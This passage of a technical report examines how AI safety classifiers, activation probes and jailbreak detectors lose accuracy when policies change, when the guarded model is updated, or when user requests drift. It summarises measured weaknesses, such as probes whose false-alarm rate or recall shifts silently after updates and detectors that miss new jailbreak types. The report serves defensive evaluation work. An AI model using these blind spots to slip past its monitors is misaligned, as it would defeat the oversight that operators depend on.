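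| 5,000 more requests banned | 60% | 1.0% | 48% |
| 5,000 harmful requests permitted | 90% | 1.4% | 24% |

It takes far fewer newly banned requests than newly permitted ones to break the operator's limits, because harmful requests are rare. Banning about 1,270 daily requests, or 0.13% of traffic, pushes recall below the 80% limit. Permitting half of the harmful requests leaves the false positive rate just within its 1.5% limit, but the filter still refuses 90% of the newly permitted requests. The filter raises 18,900 flags a day before and after either change, so the operator can't detect either change by counting flags.

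### Why a new threshold rarely helps

A new threshold only moves the cutoff along the classifier's existing ranking. Suppose the operator bans questions about lock-picking, which score around 0.05, and permits questions about testing a company's network for weaknesses, which score around 0.9. Any threshold low enough to flag the lock-picking questions also flags the network-testing questions.

A ban on its own can also block too many harmless requests when enforced this way. If 20% of harmless requests score above 0.05, a threshold that caught the lock-picking questions would block nearly 200,000 harmless requests a day.

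Moving the threshold can work if the new rules differ only in strictness and more severe content gets higher scores. In OpenAI's moderation example, a frame from a war film scored 0.38 for graphic violence. An operator opening a service for children could flag it by lowering the threshold for that category to 0.3. But a score of 0.38 may reflect the model's uncertainty rather than mild violence, so the lower threshold may also flag harmless images.

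### Policies learned in training

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier never receives the policy its developers used to label the training examples. It infers the rules from the labels, so changing the rules requires retraining.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* follow a written policy, but they too learn it in training. The policy is a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals. The developers use the constitution as follows:

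1. A language model writes requests and replies for the categories in the constitution.
2. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known attack techniques.
3. They fine-tune a language model on the results, along with collections of harmless text.

Editing the constitution doesn't change a finished classifier until the developers repeat these steps. They describe the method as flexible because a new constitution quickly yields new training data. They wrote one for chemical weapons and trained new classifiers on it. The new system refused more than 95% of attacks held out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and refusals on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

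The team had first tried prompted classifiers, which are language models given instructions with each input. It preferred fine-tuning because training can correct known weaknesses systematically and a specialised model needs less computing power. Later versions kept this approach. Cunningham and colleagues trained new classifiers on a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and set new thresholds for them. They wanted better resistance to attacks and lower costs, so their results provide little evidence of how well the method handles new rules.

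*HaloGuard 1.0* also fixes its constitution before generating any training data. Each entry describes both the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. A revision that blocked one of those uses would therefore contradict examples the classifier has already learned from.

### Policies supplied with each text

The alternative is to give the classifier the written policy T together with the text x, so that the score becomes s(x, T). If the rules change from T to T′, the classifier receives a new input, (x, T′), while the correct label for (x, T) stays the same. This turns a concept shift into a covariate shift. The error range no longer applies, because the verdict can now change along with the label. Whether it changes correctly depends on how well the classifier handles policies unlike those in its training data.

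OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator supplies a policy and some content, and the model generates reasoning about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts on policy decisions.

DynaGuard is a family of smaller models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies with simulated conversations. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 40,000 of the conversations and 40,000 examples from existing safety datasets, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples from the same mixture. Many of the rules concern business, such as a ban on discounts or a 60-day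 limit on returns, so the models learned to check conversations against arbitrary rules as well as recognise familiar harms.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar policies

Hoover and colleagues tested their DynaGuard models on 543 conversations whose rules did not appear in training. Some of the policies permit content that classifiers usually flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. DynaGuard-8B had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 60.7% for Qwen3-8B, the model they built it from, and 70.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard 3 scored only 13.1%, although the researchers gave it the policy as a custom category. A classifier that accepts policy text may therefore make little use of it.

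Much of DynaGuard's advantage comes from the variety of policies in its training data. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, training on conventional safety data raised F1 on unseen rules from 26.7% to only 33.3%, while training on the varied policies raised it to 75.4%.

A classifier can score well on unseen rules without basing its verdicts on the right rule. *LPG* (2026) tested this directly by taking conversations that broke a policy and deleting only the rules that each one broke, so that the correct verdict changed to safe. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict correctly in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B and 82% for Qwen3-4B when it generated reasoning first. DynaGuard may therefore continue to enforce a ban after an operator deletes it from the policy.

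Without any policy text, all three models defaulted to labeling conversations safe, and their F1 fell below 6%. So DynaGuard does use the policy, but not precisely enough to detect every missing rule. One explanation is that it learned which conversations tend to break rules and flags them if the remaining policy looks similar.

Real policies also contain exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one, for about 29 rules in total. The third expresses similar rules in an invented framework, whose concepts a model has to learn from the policy itself. A model succeeds only if it lists exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

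| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B, one rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These figures understate how often a system would make the right decision to block or allow. If a conversation breaks six rules, a classifier that finds five of them is marked wrong but still blocks the conversation. Errors in the answer key can also lower scores. If 1% of its labels were wrong, a perfect model would match only about 85% of answers for policies with 16 rules, and about 72% for those with 33.

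Performance also fell steeply on a less strict measure. Of all the rules that either gpt-oss-safeguard-120b or the answer key listed, 18% appeared on only one of the two lists when the rules were independent, and 52% did when the policy had exceptions and conditions. When the model checked one rule at a time, the 52% fell to 14%. It could apply most of the rules but struggled to work out how they fit together. But for this test, Zhang and colleagues had already matched each rule with its exceptions and conditions. An operator would have to do the same and run the classifier about 29 times per conversation.

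The models often wrongly applied an exception because a single phrase seemed to trigger it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 considerably with the invented frameworks but hardly at all with independent rules. GPT-5.5 declined to judge 7.9% of cases, and Zhang and colleagues left these out of its score.

*RePolicy* (2026) handles long policies by training a classifier for AI agents to select the relevant policies from a larger set before applying them. The classifier then has fewer rules to combine, but it may select the wrong ones.

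OpenAI's own test also requires a model to get several policies right at once. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was correct under every policy for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the original gpt-oss-120b, which lacks the additional training. If each text came with ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy per policy. OpenAI used internal policies for this test, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar rules than the tests by Hoover and Zhang and their colleagues.

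### Regime-Conditional Verification

An operator with a conventional classifier can also leave its weights alone and correct its verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use the classifier's internal activations to estimate when a verdict conflicts with the operator's policy:

1. Label a set of requests and replies under the new policy. In their tests, the language model GPT-5-Nano did this.
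2. Run the examples through the unchanged classifier, and record each verdict and the activations in the final layer.
3. Train two linear probes to estimate the probability that a verdict is correct. One learns from the examples that the classifier called safe, and the other from those it called unsafe.
4. In deployment, reverse any verdict whose estimated probability of being correct is below one half.

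Sandoval and Topcu treat the two possible verdicts as separate "regimes" because a safe verdict can be wrong only by missing harm, and an unsafe verdict only by blocking something harmless. Two probes, one for each verdict, gave higher agreement with the policy than a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

The method can work because the classifier started as a general language model. Its activations may still distinguish lock-picking from gardening even if both get the same low harm score. Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result before and after correction.

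| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with policy | Missed harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
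| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in every case, but the largest gains in caught harm came with more false alarms. None of the corrected classifiers would meet the example operator's limit of 1.5%, which Beaver met on WildGuardMix before the correction.

Sandoval and Topcu also trained probes that received only the classifier's confidence score. A linear probe on a single number is equivalent to a threshold on that number, so these probes show roughly what changing the threshold could achieve. Their overall agreement stayed within about 5 percentage points of the full method's, but in every comparison they caught a smaller share of the harmful items the classifier had missed, by 9 to 49 points. The classifier had confidently labeled most of those missed items safe, and a threshold cannot separate these verdicts from the correct ones.

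The closest test to a rule change involved a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not learned such a rule in training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their recall was about 12 points lower on violations of this rule than on violations of rules they had learned, and the correction reduced the gap to at most 1.8 points. On WildGuardMix, their recall also rose, but a larger gap remained. WildGuard, which had learned a similar rule, gained almost nothing from the correction.

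The method leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but it adds probes that must be trained, and refitting them to a new policy requires new labeled examples. The operator also needs access to the classifier's activations, which a service that returns only scores does not provide.

One model applies the policy to produce the labels, so any mistakes it makes carry over into the corrections. When Sandoval and Topcu compared the results with the datasets' human labels, agreement fell in at least two of the six cases. The human labelers may have followed somewhat different rules, so the corrected verdicts were not necessarily worse, but an operator should check a sample by hand.

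Refitting the probes for new traffic can take fairly few labels. Each of 100 simulated episodes introduced a harm category missing from the probes' training data. In 79 of them, an update brought recall and false alarms back to within 5 points of their earlier levels. The median number of labels used was 600. However, the updated probes had higher recall than the old ones in only 44 of those 79, so some of these updates may have fixed little.

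Chrabąszcz and colleagues propose a kind of retraining that takes less data and computation. Their classifier compares the guarded model's activations with the averages for safe and harmful prompts, and it matches specialised safety classifiers on standard benchmarks after training on as few as 1,000 examples. For a new policy, an operator could produce a new classifier by relabelling the examples and recalculating the averages on an ordinary processor.

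### Policy changes in deployed systems

OpenAI and Anthropic have both relaxed their rules after launch. OpenAI often starts with a strict policy for a new model and revises the text as it learns more about the risks. Its Safety Reasoner can apply the revised policy without retraining, but Anthropic had to retrain its classifier for the 2026 biology update.

A classifier whose policy can be changed by editing text takes more computing power to run. For some launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A trained classifier is therefore better suited to a stable, high-risk policy, and a classifier that accepts written rules is better suited to a policy that changes every few weeks.

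Editing the policy text can also adapt a model to older rules. OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss-safeguard on examples it had labeled in 2022. One of its policies had changed since then, so it adapted the policy text for the test. Both versions of the model had an F1 of 82.9%. The same edit would have had no effect on a classifier that receives only the text to be classified.

OpenAI combines the two designs to save computing power. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small trained classifiers first select content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner then judges only that content against the policy. The operator of such a system can change the rules within a subject by editing the policy, but a ban on something outside those subjects would have little effect until the operator trained another small classifier or sent much more traffic to the larger model.

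## What if the model being guarded is replaced?

Replacing the guarded model can suddenly change a safety classifier's inputs, even if users keep sending the same requests. Output classifiers receive different replies, and classifiers that read the model's internal activations receive different numbers than before for every request. A classifier fitted to the old model's weaknesses may not suit the new model's.

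### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained such probes for Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The simplest probe has two steps:

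1. Average the activations at one layer over all T tokens: h̄ = (1/T) Σ hₜ.
2. Calculate the score σ(w·h̄ + b), where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short dangerous passage. Another version therefore gives each token a score sₜ, keeps a running average, Aₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5Aₜ₋₁, and uses the highest value that the running average reaches. If 10 consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.01, but the running average reaches 0.999.

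The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. The running-average version takes almost no extra compute, because the guarded model has already computed the activations. But this also ties the probe to that model, because its weights fit that model's activations and further training can change what each activation represents. An operator could keep running the old model just to supply activations, but would lose most of the compute savings.

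### Simulated drift and real updates

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a small change in activations can ruin a probe. They trained linear probes to detect toxic comments from the activations of two small Qwen models, scaling each activation vector to length 1. To imitate a model update, they added random noise to the test examples. At σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to about 50%, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. The noise moves many scores to the wrong side of the decision boundary but leaves them far from it, so an operator who monitored only average confidence could overlook the failure.

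The paper describes this noise as 2% of the activations' length, or a turn of about 1°, but it is much larger. Independent noise of 0.02 on each of 896 activations has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. That is 60% of the original length, enough to turn the activation vector by about 31°. The paper also reports a collapse after adding the same small vector to every example. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector changes every score by nearly the same amount and should barely affect the ranking.

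Real model updates can rotate activations just as far without causing this damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which have had no chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In the reasoning models, the activations for individual prompts rotated by roughly 16° to 38°. Yet across all eight successors, AUROC on XSTest changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points. This is probably because random noise moves each text's activations differently, while an update moves the activations of similar texts in similar ways.

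Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more damage in 2,520 tests on two chat models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, lowered AUROC by at least 5 points in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Probes for harmful requests lost a median of 2.4 points of AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 points. A new threshold would not recover that loss, because Duan had already held the false positive rate at 1%. In a smaller test, probes that read the reply lost 8.2 points of AUROC, while probes that read the request lost 3.0.

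The choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Duan counted results from six layers of each model, whereas Tsatsos used the layer that best separated the training prompts.

Fine-tuning seldom erased the information that the probes needed. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Realignment also worked, and it requires no new labels or changes to the probe. This method runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the map before the probe. It repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or raise AUROC above 70%.

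Developers can also prepare for updates when they design the probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that measure a text's activations relative to those of a set of anchor texts. If an update rotates all activations together, the angles between them stay the same. On Qwen2.5-7B, one round of fine-tuning on refusals lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points. One type of anchored probe lost between 0.1 and 1.2 points on average in every setting.

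### Thresholds after an update

After an update to the model, a probe can rank requests as well as before, with the same AUROC, and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose harmless requests have normally distributed scores, and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. If the update raises every score by one standard deviation, the probe flags about 9% of harmless requests. If the update instead lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the probe flags about 0.2% of them and also misses more harmful ones.

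In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in 18 tests on 16 public model updates, with the probe and its 1% threshold unchanged. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 points, so none of these probes would have counted as damaged under Duan's criteria. In the worst case, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the example filter would block about 150,000 harmless requests a day instead of 9,900.

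The table shows the four tests in which one released chat model replaced another, the kind of update most relevant to an operator.

| Update | False positive rate, relative to before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 97.8% → 97.3% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.25 times | 77.3% → 83.9% | 98.1% → 98.1% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.03 times | 74.3% → 69.7% | 97.9% → 97.5% |
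| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 times | 73.2% → 74.1% | 97.8% → 97.7% |

The Mistral update is the most dangerous of the four because the probe misses far more harmful requests while raising fewer false positives, so users would have less reason to complain. Updates that began with a base model increased false positives more often, but those tests also used a different input format, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

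The operator can correct the false positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim reported this repair in nine tests, most of them on updates from a base model to a chat model, and it brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. It did not always restore recall, which in the worst case above was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

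Realignment does not replace this step. One version of realignment left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests, and another did so in 13. The stored prompts also have to resemble live traffic. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but they caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another benchmark.

The threshold matters even if the probe does not make the final decision. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the probe's score determines which exchanges reach the larger classifier. An update to the guarded model that raised the probe's scores would send much more traffic to the larger classifier, while one that lowered them might keep harmful exchanges from ever reaching it.

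### Replies in a new style

An output classifier reads text, so updating the guarded model does not change what a given reply means, but it does change which replies the classifier receives. OpenAI's 2025 work on "safe completions" moved from flat refusals, which are short apologies with no useful content, toward partial or redirected answers. For example, a model asked about toxic gases might explain which cleaning products not to mix but leave out how to produce a gas deliberately.

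Harmless replies can be harder to recognise when they are partial answers rather than flat refusals. A short apology looks nothing like dangerous instructions, but a partial answer may use most of the same words and leave out only a few details. A harm classifier trained on flat refusals may therefore flag more harmless replies. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but could also let through replies that include the dangerous details.

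Refusal detectors can also miss partial answers, which decline part of a request and help with the rest. Suppose a detector recognises 98% of flat refusals but only 40% of partial answers that withhold the dangerous part. The old model flatly refuses 1,000 test requests, and the detector counts 980 refusals. The new model withholds the same information, but it flatly refuses only half of the requests and partially answers the other half, so the count falls to 690. An operator might conclude that the new model is less safe when only its style has changed.

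The operator must first decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal, since changing the threshold can't resolve that. The operator can then supply the new definition as policy text, if the detector accepts it, or retrain the detector. For some purposes, such as checking whether the model revealed dangerous information, a harm classifier works better than a refusal detector.

Liang and Liao (2026), in *LS-Guard*, compared classifiers across six guarded models, which gives indirect evidence about how much the source of the replies matters. They sent harmful prompts to the models and used three other language models to label the results. WildGuard's F1 was 82% to 84% for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but only 22% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen-Plus and Gemma 1.1. The six models come from different companies and are not successive versions of one model.

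WildGuard's low scores could have a cause other than unfamiliar reply styles, because F1 also depends on the share of unsafe replies, which Liang and Liao do not report. A classifier with 85% recall and a 10% false positive rate has an F1 of 85% when 40% of replies are unsafe, but an F1 of 25% when 2% are. The F1 of each of the five existing classifiers fell by between 74% and 76% from Mistral to Gemma, which suggests a common cause in the test data or its labels.

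### Classifiers fitted to one model

Liang and Liao designed LS-Guard to take account of each guarded model's weaknesses. In their example, a classifier should always act on requests about self-harm, but a question about money laundering may be riskier with one model than with another. The correct verdict on the same request can therefore change when the model does. They built LS-Guard as follows:

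1. Send harmful prompts to each guarded model and record its replies.
2. Have three language models label each prompt and reply together. In a human check of 100 examples, 94.5% of these labels were correct.
3. Add small sets of trainable weights, called experts, to a classifier based on Llama 3 8B. One shared expert learns from all the guarded models' replies, and each of the others learns from one model's replies.
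4. For a new input x, combine the classifier's original weights W with the shared expert and the guarded model's own expert: output = Wx + γE_shared(x) + (1 − γ)E_model(x).

LS-Guard performed best with γ at about 0.7, which gives the shared expert more weight. Without the model-specific experts, F1 fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points across the six guarded models, so most of what LS-Guard learns seems to apply to all of them.

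This does not show that LS-Guard would tolerate a replacement equally well. The test removed the model-specific experts, but after a replacement the classifier would still have the old model's expert. That expert might flag requests that the new model handles safely and miss requests that the new model answers harmfully. Liang and Liao did not test this case. They recommend profiling the changed model again and retraining only its expert, which takes less work than retraining the whole classifier but still changes learned weights. Until the new expert is ready, an operator could set γ to 1 and use only the shared expert.

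### Comparison with an input filter

An input filter reads only the request, so updating the model it guards doesn't change the filter's error rates until the requests or the rules change. Duan likewise notes that classifiers that read text are easier to reuse across models than activation probes.

| Classifier | What an update changes at once | Possible response without retraining |
|---|---|---|
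| Activation probe | Activations for every request | Set a new threshold, and realign activations if the ranking is worse |
| Output classifier | Style of replies and share that are harmful | Set a new threshold if harmful and harmless replies are still distinct |
| Refusal detector | Share of replies that both decline and help | Supply a new definition, if the detector accepts one |
| Classifier fitted to one model | Which requests lead to harmful replies | Use only the shared part |
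| Input filter | Nothing | None needed at first |

Replacing the model can still immediately change how much harm the filter's misses cause. The example filter misses 1,000 harmful requests a day. If the old model answered 20% of them and the new one answers 40%, the number of harmful answers doubles from 200 to 400. A more capable model may also give more dangerous answers. The operator may then need a lower threshold, even though the classifier's error rates have not changed.

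The filter's error rates may change as users adapt to the new model. If the new model writes much better software, for example, people may ask it for more malicious code, which the filter may recognise less reliably than the requests it used to receive. A test on the day of the update would not reveal this, so the operator needs to repeat the test once users have adapted.

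## What if the inputs drift over months?

Even if the guarded model stays the same, users' requests change from month to month. In one nine-month test, a fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Other fixed classifiers lost more accuracy in less time, and some were too inaccurate for most operators even when new.

### Patterns of drift

Researchers usually distinguish four patterns of drift, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) does. They differ in what they mean for a classifier that never learns again:

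- Sudden drift replaces one stable distribution with another in a short time. When a pandemic begins, newspaper readers start to argue about lockdowns within days. A fixed classifier's error rates jump and then settle, so the operator can measure them once.
- Gradual drift mixes an old distribution with a new one that makes up a growing share. Scammers may switch from one script to another over several months, while both scripts circulate. Recall moves steadily from its value on the old script to its value on the new one.
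- Incremental drift passes through intermediate forms. Users may alter a coded insult slightly every month until it no longer resembles the original. Recall can hold for a while and then fall quickly, and a test on this month's form may not apply to next month's.
- Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution. Questions about voting become common before each election and rare afterwards. A fixed classifier's error rates return to their old values along with the old traffic.

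Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, replaced informal descriptions like these with formal definitions. They followed a 2014 survey by Gama and his coauthors in counting any change in p(x, y) over time as "concept drift", a broader term than concept shift. They call the mixing pattern "probabilistic drift" and define it by a formula, in which f is the share of the new distribution and rises from 0 to 1:

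p_now(x) = (1 − f) p_old(x) + f p_new(x)

A fixed classifier's overall recall is then the average of its recall on old and new harmful texts, weighted by their shares, as with plain and unusual wording. If the example filter catches 90% of the old scam script and 50% of the new one, its recall on scams drops below 80% once the new script makes up more than a quarter of them. An operator who tests the new script while it is still rare can therefore predict when the filter will reach its limit.

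Webb and colleagues also distinguish the magnitude of a drift, which is the distance between its start and end points, from its rate and from the length of the path between those points. A fixed classifier's error rates depend only on the current input distribution, not on how quickly it changed. Keeping the classifier fixed can be an advantage when a change is very brief, such as a one-day sale at an online shop. According to Webb and colleagues, a system that adapts to such a "blip" may lose accuracy if it fails to restore the old model afterwards.

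### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tested how a jailbreak detector ages. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat. The jailbreaks are general-purpose texts that a user can combine with any harmful request, and most come from two sources:

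- About 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website on which users voted for jailbreaks that worked. The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, they drew half in proportion to total votes and half in proportion to how fast the votes were rising.
- About 900 come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, with the dates on which they appeared. The researchers checked these by hand because many of the original labels were wrong.

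They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the first month of data, then left it unchanged for the other nine. For comparison, they retrained other copies every week, using either the correct labels or the detector's own verdicts.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Last month, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
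| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | not listed |

At the end of the test, the fixed detector still met the example operator's limits of at least 80% recall and at most a 1.5% false positive rate. It would not have met a stricter limit of a 1% miss rate. If the miss rate rose steadily from 0.2% to 5.5%, it passed 1% after about six weeks.

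The size of the loss is uncertain. Over ten training runs, the margin of error for recall was 2 percentage points for the fixed detector and less than 0.1 for the retrained ones. The last-month figures come from a single run. If the harmless requests were spread evenly over the period, the last month had about 2,000 of them, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means only two false alarms.

The test also simplifies real traffic. About three quarters of the jailbreaks are copies of at most 76 texts, each combined with a different harmful request, and website votes determined how often each text appeared. The researchers introduced each text on the day its net votes peaked, which leaves out its earlier spread. They included only single messages and assumed attackers did not adapt to the detector, although real users may react to its refusals. The data are from 2023, so they do not show how quickly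 jailbreaks change today.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining changes the detector's weights, but this experiment shows how much of the loss an operator could avoid without paying for new labels. Piet and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train the detector on one month of correctly labeled requests.
2. Use it to label all of the next week's requests.
3. Add those requests to the training set as if the labels were correct, and retrain.
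4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 every week.

A detector can keep up with gradual drift by retraining on its own labels, as long as new jailbreaks still resemble earlier ones. Suppose every jailbreak contains ten characteristic phrases, and the detector flags any message containing at least five phrases it was trained on. If users replace one of the original phrases each month, a fixed detector fails in the sixth month, when only four of them remain. A detector that retrains every month still recognises nine of the ten phrases, so it labels the message correctly and learns the tenth.

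If users replaced all ten phrases at once, the detector would label the new jailbreaks harmless, and retraining would reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on two types of automatically generated attack that the dataset lacked. Among the attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other.

Self-labeling can fail under slow drift too. With one week of initial labeled data instead of a month, weekly self-labeling reached 97.3% recall at a 0.3% false positive rate. Self-labeling every two months gave 95.5%, the same as never retraining, while retraining on correct labels gave 99.6% even at that interval. Retraining only on the half of the data where the detector's confidence was lowest, to save money, also removed the benefit. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the fixed detector's.

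For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues propose a monitor that can run alongside a fixed classifier. It checks whether the text surrounding a suspicious request also makes a language model answer other harmful questions. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of successful attacks from the two unseen types, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. But on the main dataset it caught only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts at a 1% false positive rate, so it is better as an addition to the classifier than as a replacement.

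### General language and harmful language

Only drift in harmful requests can change recall, but a measure of drift across all traffic mostly reflects harmless requests. If 1% of requests are harmful, replacing all of them with new kinds of harmful requests changes at most 1% of the traffic but could reduce recall from 90% to zero. A major news story might change 20% of the traffic without affecting recall.

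Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, measured both kinds of drift in Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. They trained a small language model on earlier comments, set its threshold to catch at least 85% of toxic ones, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. Seven monitors compared the 2017 comments with earlier ones:

| Monitor | Change | Alarm level | Alarm |
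|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two sets of texts | 0.078 | 0.30 | No |
| Average uncertainty of the classifier | +0.007 | 0.03 | No |
| Average toxicity score | −0.001 | 0.03 | No |
| Share of comments flagged | −0.1 points | not listed | No |
| Share of comments that attack an identity group | +3.3 points | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Average identity-attack rating | +0.031 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | +1.2 points | 0.5 points | Yes |

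Xin and colleagues conclude that harmful language can change while general language appears stable. The fact that the text alarm did not trigger is weak evidence for this because its threshold was very high. In a second experiment, they applied a classifier to a different dataset of deliberately difficult examples of hate speech and harmless text. The classifier's recall was only 71%, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 63% of harmless texts. The text distance was 0.28, still too low to trigger the alarm.

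All three monitors that raised an alarm on Civil Comments used human labels. The other four, which needed only the texts or the classifier's scores, raised none, so an operator without labels would have received no warning from this system. Other statistical alarms might do better.

The fixed classifier's recall in 2017 was 84.5%, just below the 85% target. About half of the test comments were toxic. If about half of the earlier comments were too, the figures imply that recall fell from about 87% and the false positive rate rose from about 19% to 21.5%. The share of comments flagged hardly changed because the extra false alarms offset the extra misses.

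Retraining on 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the classifier was likely to get them wrong, raised recall to 87.8% and left the false positive rate at about 21%. Xin and colleagues report 85.0% recall with 800 random comments, but their figure for missed comments does not match that recall, so the benefit over random selection is uncertain.

New topics may degrade a classifier's performance more than changes in how people insult each other. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) attributes most of the performance loss over time in its datasets to new topics. The effect was larger in datasets that covered a longer period or were collected by keyword search, especially with words tied to particular events. But the study did not examine other kinds of language change, so they could still be a cause elsewhere.

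### Earlier studies of hate speech classifiers

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) studied 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had rejected about 6.6% of them. The researchers trained one classifier on the first year of comments and another on the same number of comments drawn from the whole period, then tested both on comments from the last eight months.

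The pandemic caused a sudden drift in this period. After preprocessing, the word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. The older classifier's F1 fell from 65.5% in November 2019 to 59.3% in February, 52.5% in March and 47.3% in June.

Ageing did not cause all of this loss. The F1 of the classifier trained on newer data also fell, from 69.3% to 57.2%, so the later comments may have been harder to judge. But only about a third of that classifier's training data came from the test period, so it may have aged too.

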